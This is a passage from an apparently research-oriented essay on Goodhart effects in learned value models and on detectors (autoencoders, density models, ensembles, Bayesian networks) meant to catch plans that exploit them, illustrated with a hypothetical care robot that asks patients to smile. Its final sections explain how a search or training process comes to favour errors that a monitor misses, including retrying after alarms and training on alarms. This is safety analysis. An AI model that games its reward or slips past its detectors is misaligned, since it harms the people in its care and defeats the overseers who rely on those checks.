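Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart. Worlds in which a measure takes an extreme value may be very different from the ordinary worlds in which people observed how the measure relates to the goal. They distinguish this from regressional Goodhart, in which optimizing the measure also selects for noise, as in the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems about agents, relates this distinction to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional Goodhart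 seems the easiest to deal with, by Bayesian correction. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply as the optimization gets stronger.

Extremal Goodhart can happen because the learned formula is too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. A typical case is a low-degree polynomial whose missing terms are small in the observed range and large outside it. Suppose a patient's wellbeing with t hours of company a day is t − 0.1t², and nurses have recorded visits of up to an hour. If the visits are spread evenly over that range, the best straight line through the origin is V̂ = 0.925t, which is off by at most 0.025 within it. A planner that uses this line and can choose up to ten hours chooses ten, where the predicted wellbeing is 9.25 and the true value is zero. With a limit of five hours, the planner would have chosen five, which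 has the highest true value, 2.5.

It can also happen when the regime changes, so that even a correctly learned relationship stops holding beyond some boundary. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. The way wind speed varies with height also changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. A more flexible formula would help with the patient's visits if the nurses' data were precise enough to reveal the curve, but it would not help with a change in regime, because data from one side of the boundary may not show what happens on the other.

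A planner can also change a relationship by acting on it, even without reaching an extreme score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart. In their example, engineers use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be accurate before construction, but enough windmills in one area will change the wind. The robot's request for a smile is another example.

### Planning as an attack on the planner's own model

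*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of these ideas on working planners. The reward function was known exactly, but the dynamics model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, was learned. A planner used this network to predict the total reward of a sequence of actions and searched for the sequence with the highest prediction. The predicted total therefore corresponds to V̂, and it is too high wherever the network predicts better consequences than the actions would have.

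Boney and colleagues write, "Planning is effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model." An attacker fools an image classifier by adjusting the image until the classifier gives the desired answer. Similarly, a planner adjusts its actions until the dynamics model predicts a high reward, which can happen because the actions are good or because the model is wrong about them. A more efficient planner is more likely to exploit the model's errors. Boney and colleagues suggest that this may be why gradient-based planning had not been widely used, even though gradient methods train networks very efficiently.

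Their first demonstration used a simulated chemical reactor with two feeds, one product and three valves. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. They trained the dynamics model on about half a million steps of operation under an existing control system with randomly chosen targets. The planner then optimized the valve settings for the next 30 hours, divided into 300 steps. It started from the existing system's plan and adjusted it 10,000 times with Adam, a standard gradient method.

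The resulting plan changed the valves abruptly. When Boney and colleagues ran it in the simulator, the outcome differed greatly from the prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit of 3,000 kPa. (This figure comes from their appendix. The main text has 300, which must be a mistake, because the target pressure was 2,850.) The training data all came from the existing control system, so it included many examples of sensible operation but few or no examples of the settings the planner reached.

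As a remedy, Boney and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder on the same data. This network receives a short stretch of recorded measurements and actions with random noise added, and learns to remove the noise. When a stretch x resembles the records, the network's output g(x) should be close to x, and for an unfamiliar stretch the difference should be large. The planner then maximised

G − α Σ ‖g(x) − x‖²

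where G is the predicted total reward, the sum runs over short stretches of the plan, and α sets how much unfamiliarity counts. This builds a familiarity score into the search itself, so the planner can trade a little unfamiliarity for more predicted reward. With the penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than under the existing control system, and its behaviour stayed close to the prediction.

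The larger experiments used simulated bodies such as Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with six joints that is rewarded for its forward speed. Boney and colleagues trained three dynamics models with PETS, an established method that combines the predictions of an ensemble of networks, and ran each model for five episodes with four planners. Two planners used Adam, and the other two used the cross-entropy method, which searches without gradients by drawing a batch of plans, keeping the highest-scoring ones and drawing the next batch near them.

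| Planner in Half-cheetah | Average total reward, no penalty | Average total reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 10,955 ± 2,865 | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | failed | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

Without the penalty, planning with Adam produced actions that drove the simulator into unstable states, so there was no score. With the penalty, Adam did about as well as the penalised cross-entropy method. The penalty's benefit to the cross-entropy method is less certain, because the gain of about 2,000 is smaller than the spread of scores either with or without the penalty. The dynamics models were the same throughout, so the failure came from combining them with a stronger search. The ensemble did not prevent this failure, even though PETS uses one partly to keep planning under control.

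In Cartpole, where a moving cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, the penalty made no noticeable difference. The learned model was very good after a few episodes, and the planners stayed close to the training data even without it. Boney and colleagues attribute the contrast to the action space, which has one dimension in Cartpole and six in Half-cheetah. This is plausible, because each additional dimension gives the search more directions in which the model may be wrong. But the models also differed in accuracy between the two tasks, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

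Boney and colleagues take the reactor, which has only three valves and a large training set, as evidence that planning with a learned model needs a penalty even in a low-dimensional environment. But a 300-step plan for three valves contains 900 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 in Cartpole, where the planners looked 25 steps ahead, and 180 in Half-cheetah, where they looked 30 steps ahead. The length of the plan and the effort of the search therefore probably matter as well as the number of controls. The study's clearest evidence concerns the strength of the optimizer, because only the planner changed between the two unpenalised runs in Half-cheetah.

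### Whether the planner exploits the penalty too

Boney and colleagues point out a dilemma in their own method. The familiarity model is a neural network as well, so it has weaknesses of its own, and a planner could exploit them just as it exploits those of the dynamics model. They nevertheless claim that planning will not exploit the autoencoder's errors, because a denoising autoencoder, unlike most other models of familiarity, explicitly learns in which direction the data become more probable. The theory behind this is that the best possible denoiser moves an input x by

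g(x) − x = σ² ∇ log p(x)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in training and p is the probability density of the noisy data. A planner that adds this movement to its own gradient gets a push towards familiar plans at every step.

Boney and colleagues tried using the movement in this way in their experiments, found no benefit and settled on the simpler method of penalising its squared length. The two methods differ in the gaps between clusters of data. The movement has length zero where the density p is at a peak, but also at the lowest point between two equal peaks, where the pulls from both sides cancel. Boney and colleagues mention that a step with the left foot or with the right foot can work while the motions in between can be very bad. A motion exactly halfway between the two could get no penalty even though nothing like it is in the records. The slightest deviation would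 push a planner that follows the movement away from such a point, but a planner that minimises the movement's length could settle there. So their reason for trusting the autoencoder does not fully apply to the method they settled on, and even if it did, it would not cover errors in an imperfect denoiser.

The experiments support the method more strongly than the theory does. In the reactor, the planner made 10,000 rounds of adjustments against the autoencoder and still produced a plan that worked. In Half-cheetah, the penalty tended to be large where the dynamics model was inaccurate. When Boney and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a simpler familiarity model, a normal distribution fitted to the recorded states and actions, planning improved for the first few episodes and then got stuck on a poor solution. The experiments therefore show that one familiarity model withstood the searches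 they ran. How much more search it would have withstood is unknown, and attackers use methods designed specifically to defeat detectors.

The penalty can also limit learning when it is used throughout training. When Boney and colleagues tried this, the agent learned to run within a couple of episodes but stopped improving after about ten, and never reached the level PETS reaches after 300. They attribute this mostly to a lack of exploration, because an agent that avoids unfamiliar behaviour does not collect the data that would make better behaviour familiar. Adding random noise to its actions improved the final result. The penalised planners in the table did better because they used models that PETS had trained for 300 episodes without the penalty.

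### Designs that fool the model

Engineers who design proteins, materials or robot bodies from a fixed set of past experiments have the same problem. They train a network to predict how well a design will perform, then adjust a design to raise the prediction. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) explains why this often fails when a design has many dimensions. Valid designs then occupy a thin region of the space of all possible inputs, and most directions lead out of it. If the network overestimates some inputs outside the region, the search moves towards them and may return something that is not a valid protein.

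Their remedy changes the value model and leaves the search as it is. During training, the program repeatedly takes a design from the data and adjusts it in 50 gradient steps to raise its predicted score. It then trains the network to give lower scores to the designs it has found in this way. Lowering these scores alone could also drag down the scores of designs in the data, so the training objective raises those. With y for a design's measured performance, the network minimises

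½ · average over data of (V̂(x) − y)² + α · (average V̂ over found designs − average V̂ over data)

The factor α sets the strength of the correction. If α is too small, the network may still overestimate, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the data.

Each round of this training tests the network on inputs that a planner would reach and ordinary testing leaves out, but nobody measures how good the found designs are. The program lowers their scores whether they are worthless or excellent, which protects against overestimates but also means missing some good designs. The final search also uses 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training has corrected the network. Trabucco and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the network does not overestimate unfamiliar designs close to the data, but this guarantee does not extend to designs far from it. Their method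 was the best on four of seven design tasks and beat the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16 overall. They also report that its results were quite stable when they changed the number of search steps.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, criticise the method on this point. The found designs come from a limited number of gradient steps, so they cover only a local part of the unfamiliar region. A different search, or a longer one, may leave that part. Dao and colleagues therefore propose a correction that does not depend on which inputs a particular search visits. They measure the network's sharpness, which is the largest change in its average prediction when its parameters shift by a small amount:

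R(ω) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of | average V̂(x; ω + δ) − average V̂(x; ω) |

Here ω stands for the network's parameters, δ for the shift and ρ for its maximum size. For small shifts, R is approximately ρ times the length of the gradient of the average prediction with respect to ω. Training calculates this quantity and keeps it below a chosen limit.

Dao and colleagues assume that some small shift of the parameters would turn the network into the true function. If no small shift changes the predictions much, then the network must already be close to the true function. They add their correction to existing methods, including ones that regularize the search, and report that it often improves performance, by up to 9.6%.

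The assumption that a small parameter shift could reach the true function is weak for a learned value concept. A network that has learned to count smiles may need very different parameters to recognise wellbeing, so its predictions could be wrong even if small shifts barely change them. R also measures the change in an average over many inputs, where large changes at individual inputs can cancel out. The planner, however, chooses a single plan, usually one with an unusually high score.

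## Why can a detector report familiarity where the value concept has failed?

A detector compares a plan with the training data only in the features it represents, and the value concept may have failed because of some other feature. The detector can therefore report a plan as familiar even when it differs from the training data in many ways, as the plans that a strong search produces often do. The value model may also overrate a plan that really is familiar.

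### The care robot with two features

Suppose the robot's software measures two things in each film: how broadly the patient smiles (s) and how relaxed the patient's breathing and posture are (w). In the nurses' scenes, s and w are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.95. True wellbeing follows w, but s predicts the nurses' marks almost as well, and the value model has learned to use s. The planner asks a patient to smile, which produces s = 2 and w = 0. The value model scores this plan at 2, but the plan's true value is 0.

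Whether a detector notices depends on what it measures:

| What the detector measures | Distance of this plan from the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Smile s | 2.0 |
| Sum s + w | 1.0 |
| Difference s − w | 6.3 |
| s and w jointly | 6.4 |

The joint distance in the last row is the square root of (s² − 2ρsw + w²)/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. With an alarm threshold of 3, only the last two detectors raise an alarm. About one training scene in 22 has a smile measurement at least 2 away from the average, so a measurement that far out is too common to trigger a detector that measures only smiles. About one scene in 800 million would have a joint distance of 6.4 or more.

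The detector that uses the sum draws on both features but still misses the plan, because the two features conflict and their sum is unremarkable. The sum accounts for 97.5% of the variation in the training scenes, so a method that compresses the two measurements to one number will keep the sum and discard the difference. A detector that compares only these compressed numbers therefore misses the plan too. But an autoencoder that rebuilds both measurements from the sum would get s = 1 and w = 1, and would raise an alarm because its reconstruction error would be 6.3 times the usual size.

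Even the joint detector reports only that the combination is unusual. It gives the same distance to a comfortable patient with frozen face muscles (s = 0, w = 2), whom the value model underrates. If a patient's pain left no trace in breathing, posture or anything else on the film, no detector that works from the film could detect it.

### Detectors that share the value model's network

Engineers often compute a detector's score from the value model's internal features, because a detector that compared raw pixels would respond to new curtains or a different camera angle. If h(x) denotes the features that the network computes from a film x, the value model has the form v(h(x)) and the detector has the form d(h(x)). Two films with the same features therefore get the same value score and the same familiarity score, whatever v and d are. Training d on more films doesn't help, because the difference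 between the two films is lost before d receives its input.

Training does little to preserve a distinction that doesn't improve a network's predictions. In the nurses' scenes, breathing adds almost nothing to what the smile already predicts, so the network may drop it. The value model then overrates the patient who smiles on request, and the detector lacks the feature that would have revealed the error. Suppose the value model is wrong about 1% of plans and the detector misses 1% of unfamiliar ones. If these failures were independent, one plan in 10,000 would have an undetected error, but if both come from the same missing distinction, it could be as many as one in 100.

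Feature collapse occurs when a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. Suppose 95% of the scenes that break the value concept have the same feature distribution as ordinary scenes. A detector that uses only these features will flag that 95% at the same rate as it flags ordinary scenes. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it can catch at most 5% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 6%, of the scenes that break the concept, however it computes its score.

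Detectors don't have to share features with the value model. A separate network trained to predict breathing rate, or to record what the robot said before the smile, would have to keep distinctions that the nurses' marks don't require. But the designer would have to guess in advance that these distinctions matter.

### Density models that prefer foreign images

A density model learns how probability is spread over the inputs in its training data, so a detector can raise an alarm when an input's density p(x) is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this idea, which dates back to at least 1994, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a network that computes exact densities for images, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. They then compared its scores for new CIFAR-10 images with its scores for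 SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They repeated the test with FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) as the training data and MNIST (handwritten digits) as the comparison. The scores are in bits per dimension, and a lower score means a higher density.

| Training images | Score for new images of the same kind | Score for foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

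The model assigned higher likelihood to house numbers (SVHN) than to the kind of photograph it was trained on (CIFAR-10). Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap of about 1.1 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 2^3,300 in density. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted, so outliers did not cause the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other types of density model that work quite differently. A Glow model trained on faces also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have avoided it.

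Glow turns an image x into a code f(x) by reversible steps, and its density is the product of two factors:

p(x) = p_z(f(x)) · |∂f/∂x|

The first factor is the density of the code, and the second measures how much the transformation stretches space around x. The codes of house numbers had slightly lower densities, as they should, but the second factor was high enough to outweigh this. Nalisnick and colleagues then built a version in which the second factor is the same for all images, and it still assigned higher density to house numbers. They attribute the difference in this version to the averages and variances of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model.

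Differences in variance can produce this effect. If a normal distribution is fitted to data with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, foreign data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 lie closer to its peak. Their average log density is therefore higher by 0.375 per dimension, which adds up to a large gap over thousands of dimensions. If the model is instead fitted to the narrow data, the wide data score lower by 1.5 per dimension. Glow was similarly one-sided, as the version trained on images of house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs.

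The reply *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) calls these pairs of image collections trivially separable. It therefore judges newer density models by how well a simple classifier can separate familiar from foreign images using only the model's likelihood. The pixels contain enough information to tell a truck from a house number, and the density models had access to all of it, but the single number they computed did not rank images by familiarity. A robot with such a detector might rate a dark, nearly uniform picture as more familiar than any scene the nurses marked.

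### Typicality

One reply to these results is that high density is the wrong test. Take a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Its density is highest where every coordinate is zero, and a sample's log density is lower than that peak's by about 1,536 on average. But a random sample practically never lands near the peak. Samples nearly always lie between 53 and 58 units away, because there is so much more space at that distance.

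A typicality test therefore raises an alarm when the density is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. If H is the average of −log p(x) over familiar inputs, the test flags x when

| −log p(x) − H | > δ

for some chosen margin δ. House numbers whose density lies well above that of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs would fail this test, so it repairs the particular mistake that Nalisnick and colleagues found.

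But the typicality test still reduces each input to its density. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the point where every coordinate equals 1 lies √3,072 ≈ 55.4 units from the centre, so its density is almost exactly average. The test accepts this point, although 3,072 independent random draws would never all come out the same. The test catches foreign inputs only when their density is unusual, and a planner can change a plan in many ways without changing its density. Fitting the density model to a network's features instead of the pixels would remove much irrelevant detail, but feature collapse would then limit what the test could catch.

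### When nobody can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies mathematically whether some learning method could always find a better familiarity score, if one exists. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the results. During training, the learner receives only examples from the familiar distribution. At test time, an unknown share α of inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution, and the learner has to sort familiar inputs into their classes and reject the rest.

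Detection is learnable if some method's expected error approaches that of the best available detector as the number of examples grows. The same rate of convergence must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable with any nontrivial set of detectors when all combinations are allowed, because the two distributions can overlap, meaning that both can produce the same inputs.

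Suppose the value concept has failed in a share α of the care robot's scenes, and the rest are ordinary scenes from the nurses. Half of the ordinary scenes show a smiling patient, and every scene where the concept has failed looks just like one of these. A detector that accepts smiling patients misses every failure, so it makes an error on a share α of all scenes. A detector that rejects them wrongly rejects half of the ordinary scenes, a share of (1 − α)/2.

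| Share α of scenes in which the concept has failed | Error if the detector accepts smiles | Error if it rejects smiles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 45% |
| 90% | 90% | 5% |

The training data are the same in both rows, so no learning method can make the right choice in both. Fang and colleagues express the problem as a condition that any learnable case must meet:

inf R_α = (1 − α) · inf R_in + α · inf R_out

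The left side is the lowest error that one detector can reach on the mixture. The right side adds up the lowest errors that separate detectors can reach on familiar inputs (R_in) and unfamiliar ones (R_out). With α = 10%, the left side is 10%, but the right side is zero because one detector can accept everything and the other can reject everything. Armstrong's measure of splintering makes a similar comparison.

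Even without overlap, detection may not be learnable if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning works. Fang and colleagues prove that it doesn't guarantee this for detection and, under mild further assumptions, makes detection unlearnable. When there is only one familiar class and the number of possible inputs is finite, detection is learnable only if the class contains almost every conceivable detector. This is because the familiar inputs could be any subset of the possible inputs, and the class needs a detector that accepts exactly that subset.

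For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so meeting it gives little practical assurance.

The results are more favourable when the learner faces only a limited number of familiar distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, one detector is nearly optimal both on that distribution and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can succeed when unfamiliar images clearly differ in content and style, but that we should not expect a single algorithm to work everywhere.

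These theorems describe the worst case, and many systems will receive unfamiliar inputs that are easy to detect. The worst case is more relevant when a planner selects the inputs, because it may choose ones that the detector handles badly. The theorems also concern only novelty. A method that detected every new kind of scene would still accept a familiar kind that the value model had always scored wrongly.

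### Ensembles that agree on an error

Detectors based on disagreement, such as ensembles, work only when their models make different mistakes. Write the score of model i for plan a as

V̂_i(a) = V(a) + c(a) + e_i(a)

where c(a) is the error that all the models share and e_i(a) is the error specific to model i. Averaging five models reduces the individual errors, by a factor of √5 if they are independent and equally large, and leaves c(a) as it was. The spread between the scores depends only on the individual errors. Suppose five models score the requested smile at 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, and its true value is zero. Their average is 6.0 and their standard deviation is 0.14, so the ensemble reports high value and almost no uncertainty.

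Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran an early test with language models. They treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model", as the true value and used it to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels. These models differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In some runs, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance.

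With best-of-N and up to 12,500 candidate answers, all three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by as much as about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never fell as N grew under the lowest-score and variance rules. With noisy labels, it eventually fell under the average rule, because one model that greatly overrates an answer also raises the average. Coste and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which changes the answering model itself. There, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced the decline in gold score but did not prevent it. Adding a small penalty on KL divergence from the original model prevented the decline without noticeably worsening the answers. Without an ensemble, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, and the answers got worse.

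All five models learned from the same labels and started from the same pretrained network, so the experiment mainly shows that disagreement catches errors that depend on the random seed. Using a gold model to score answers also hides errors it shares with the small models. If they all overrate long lists, an answer full of lists counts as an improvement.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels and varied whether reward models shared pretraining. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then turned each one into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the largest size, accuracy on a summarization task was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of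 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining tended to overrate each other's choices.

They then built ensembles of five. On the summarization task, a larger reward model compared the best-of-N choices with unselected summaries:

| Reward used for selection | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
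| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

The order fits the idea that models with a common origin share more errors, though the gaps are modest. Under reinforcement learning, even the ensembles with separate pretraining sometimes rewarded changes that people had not asked for. In a task about helpful answers, roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

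All members of the ensemble agreed that these changes were improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, but may all extend the same trend far from the training data. Five models that have each learned that slightly longer summaries are slightly better will agree that very long ones are much better. Armstrong's proposal would avoid this if the candidates included another natural extension of the reward, such as one that stops rewarding length beyond a point. But changing the random seed produces only the extensions that training tends to find.

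Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three small output layers on one shared network and reached about the same gold score as three full reward models. Both versions used the same pretrained language model, so the result is little evidence about whether separate pretraining helps. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models that combine several expert networks, cites a comparison in which ensembles with small trainable additions inside the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with only separate output layers. It also cites earlier work on the importance of diverse reward signals.

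### Searching for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, turned disagreement into a search target. They trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model R₁ scores highly and a second reward model R₂ scores very low. The training reward was

R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ exceeded the average it gives to ordinary answers, with λ between 8 and 12. They kept only answers for which the disagreement was far above the normal range.

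The search found flaws in three reward models that ranked among the best at the time. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. For each method, four annotators judged 50 pairs, each containing one of these answers and an ordinary one, without knowing which was which. They agreed that the target model had scored the worse answer higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs. For answers from ordinary reinforcement learning that had run too long, the figures for the same models were only 18 to 24%.

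Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement predicts quality, as scored by a gold model. The correlation was −0.05 among ordinary answers, which made disagreement practically useless for telling better answers from worse ones, and −0.70 among the answers from their search. They conclude that disagreement is informative when it is large, and that subtracting it from every score during training may mostly add noise. The stronger correlation is probably due in part to how they chose the answers. R₁ is high for all of them, so a large disagreement means a low R₂, and R₂ is fairly accurate on these odd answers.

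They then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad answers, trained a new reward model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Reinforcement learning against the new reward model improved answers for two to three times as many steps as before, but their best quality was only slightly higher. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding many more of these answers made the results worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar.

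When attacks stop succeeding, the search is no longer finding answers on which R₁ and R₂ strongly disagree. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that all the reward models overrate. For the care robot, the search would find gestures that only one of two value models wrongly scores as wellbeing. If both models had learned to count smiles, a requested smile would score highly with both, and the search would avoid it because the formula penalises a high R₂.

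### Bayesian neural networks

Instead of comparing five networks, a detector could in principle compare every network that fits the training data. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights ω, and it averages the predictions of all possible weights according to how well they explain the data D. It can then separate two reasons for an uncertain prediction. If every plausible network gives a 50% chance that a patient is well, the case is ambiguous and more data may not help. If half of them say 100% and the other half 0%, the data have not settled the question. The average prediction is 50% in both cases. The difference between them is the mutual information

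I = H[y | x, D] − E_ω H[y | x, ω]

where y is the label and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin. In the first case I = 1 − 1 = 0, and in the second I = 1 − 0 = 1. A detector can raise an alarm when I is high.

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that such a network cannot be fooled into a confident mistake if it meets two conditions. First, it must fit the training data perfectly and give the same output when an input changes in any way that preserves its correct label. Second, its uncertainty must rise quickly enough away from the training data. They illustrate the first condition with two concentric spheres, one for each class. Other researchers had trained an ordinary network on 50 million points from these spheres and still found errors on them. A network whose output doesn't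 change under rotation needs only one point from each sphere.

The proof divides all inputs into two groups. In a small region around each training point, the network's output barely changes, so it gives the same confident answer as at that point. Outside these regions, the second condition makes the network uncertain. Neither group can therefore contain a confident error.

Gal and Smith stress that they do not prove such a network exists. The proof also assumes that inputs close to a training point should have the same label, and this assumption fails for the care robot. A film of a patient who smiles on request may lie very close to a film of a happy patient. The ideal network would then be confident, and its answer would count as correct under the theorem. The first condition has a related weakness, because people must know which changes leave the label the same. If engineers decide that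 what was said before the smile doesn't matter, they build the error into the network.

Experiments tested how closely real networks approach the ideal. Gal and Smith generated 5,000 images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 by a method that gave them the exact density of every image. They drew networks from the Bayesian distribution with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very accurate sampling method that is too slow for large data sets. Uncertainty was high where density was low, as the second condition requires. They then ran an attack that had won a 2017 competition, and compared it with random noise of the same size:

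| Network | Largest allowed change | Attack changes the label | Noise changes the label | Average entropy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Bayesian | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
| Bayesian | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |

With the larger change, the attack nearly always fooled the ordinary network and left it very confident. The attack was only somewhat more effective than noise against the Bayesian network, whose entropy rose. But the Bayesian network was far more sensitive to noise than the ordinary one, so a detector based on it might raise more false alarms.

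Larger systems need an approximation that takes less computation. One option is dropout, which means switching off a random part of the network at each prediction and measuring how much the predictions vary. On handwritten digits, Gal and Smith found "holes", places far from the training data where the dropout network's uncertainty was low but the accurate method's was not. They exploited these holes with an attack that needs no gradients. It lays a grid over a two-dimensional map of images, measures the network's uncertainty at each grid point and picks the low-uncertainty points farthest from the data. The network classified the resulting garbage images with high confidence. An ensemble of dropout networks closed some of the holes but not all.

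A planner that avoids uncertain plans similarly searches for holes, the places where the detector wrongly reports familiarity, but over a much larger space than a two-dimensional map. The accurate method did well on small images of three digits, which is weak evidence that it would work for networks that judge a patient's wellbeing from film.

### What each kind of detector catches

Familiarity detectors, such as the denoising autoencoder in Boney and colleagues' reactor planner, catch plans that push measured quantities outside their usual ranges or into unusual combinations. Density models can recognise foreign inputs that vary more than the training data, and a typicality test can also recognise those that vary much less. In the nursing home, such detectors would help catch a broken camera or a room unlike any in the nurses' scenes.

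Ensembles catch errors that depend on chance details of training. They help most when the labels are noisy, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, and they catch more errors when their members are pretrained separately. A second reward model is good at exposing odd flaws in the first, such as rewarding missing punctuation, provided it doesn't have the same flaw. Bayesian networks with accurate sampling catch many small changes designed to flip a label, and dropout catches some of the same cases with less computation.

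All the detectors have trouble catching a smile that the robot requested when they work from the same film and the same marks as the value model. A simple detector would catch it if it recorded whether the robot had asked for the smile, because no one asked for smiles in the nurses' scenes. But the robot might find another way to make a patient smile, such as telling a joke, and the detector might miss this because jokes were probably part of ordinary care.

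## What happens when the search must also satisfy the detector?

If the care robot's detector blocks every request for a smile, the highest-scoring plan left may be to tell jokes to a patient who needs a doctor. When alarms influence which plan the robot carries out, the search favours plans that score highly and raise no alarm, including those that the value concept wrongly scores highly and the detector misses. This can happen even if the robot doesn't know about the detector or try to deceive anyone.

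### How alarms become part of the search

The most direct way is a penalty. The planner maximises

V̂(a) − λD(a)

where D(a) is the detector's score for plan a, higher for more suspicious plans, and λ sets how much that score counts. Boney and colleagues' familiarity penalty for the chemical reactor works like this.

A planner may also be able to try again after an alarm. Suppose the value concept fails on all the plans the planner ranks highest, and the detector catches each with 99% probability, independently of the others. If the planner replaces every rejected plan with a new one, the chance that an error gets past the detector is 63% within 100 attempts and over 99% within 500. In practice a detector usually treats similar plans alike, so slight variations on a rejected plan would be rejected too, and the planner would have to find something different.

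Developers may train the system itself on the detector's alarms by lowering its reward whenever one goes off. Training then reduces the behaviour that set off the alarms. The system may learn to look after patients better, or it may learn a form of the same mistake that the detector misses. Both stop the alarms, so the penalty does not favour better care.

Designers can also select for errors that the detector misses, by keeping the version of the system that raises the fewest alarms. Suppose version A proposes an overrated plan in 2% of cases, and the detector catches 90% of these. Version B does so in 4% of cases, but in a form that the detector catches only 25% of the time. Version A sets off alarms in 1.8% of cases and version B in 1%, so the designers keep B. But B makes undetected errors in 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for A.

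Many safety proposals use helper systems to train or check a main system, which is the one that acts in the world. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that the risk of the main system exploiting a helper's errors depends on its incentive and its ability to do so. The incentive is strongest when the helper supplies the training signal, because training then rewards exploiting the helper. A single check after training creates much less incentive. But a developer is unlikely to scrap an expensive system because it failed one check, and will probably adjust the training and try again, which gives the system several chances to pass by exploiting an error. Some incentive remains even if developers use the helper only to decide when to abort a training run or which settings to change. FAR.AI compares this to researchers who overfit to a test set by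 consulting it too often.

A system can exploit another that is much more complex than itself. Researchers at FAR.AI trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Their program started from random play and won decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% against a hardened version. Both sides in Go train to win, so this result shows how easy exploitation can be, but not how often a main system would have an incentive to exploit its detector.

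### Directions in which the detector's features do not change

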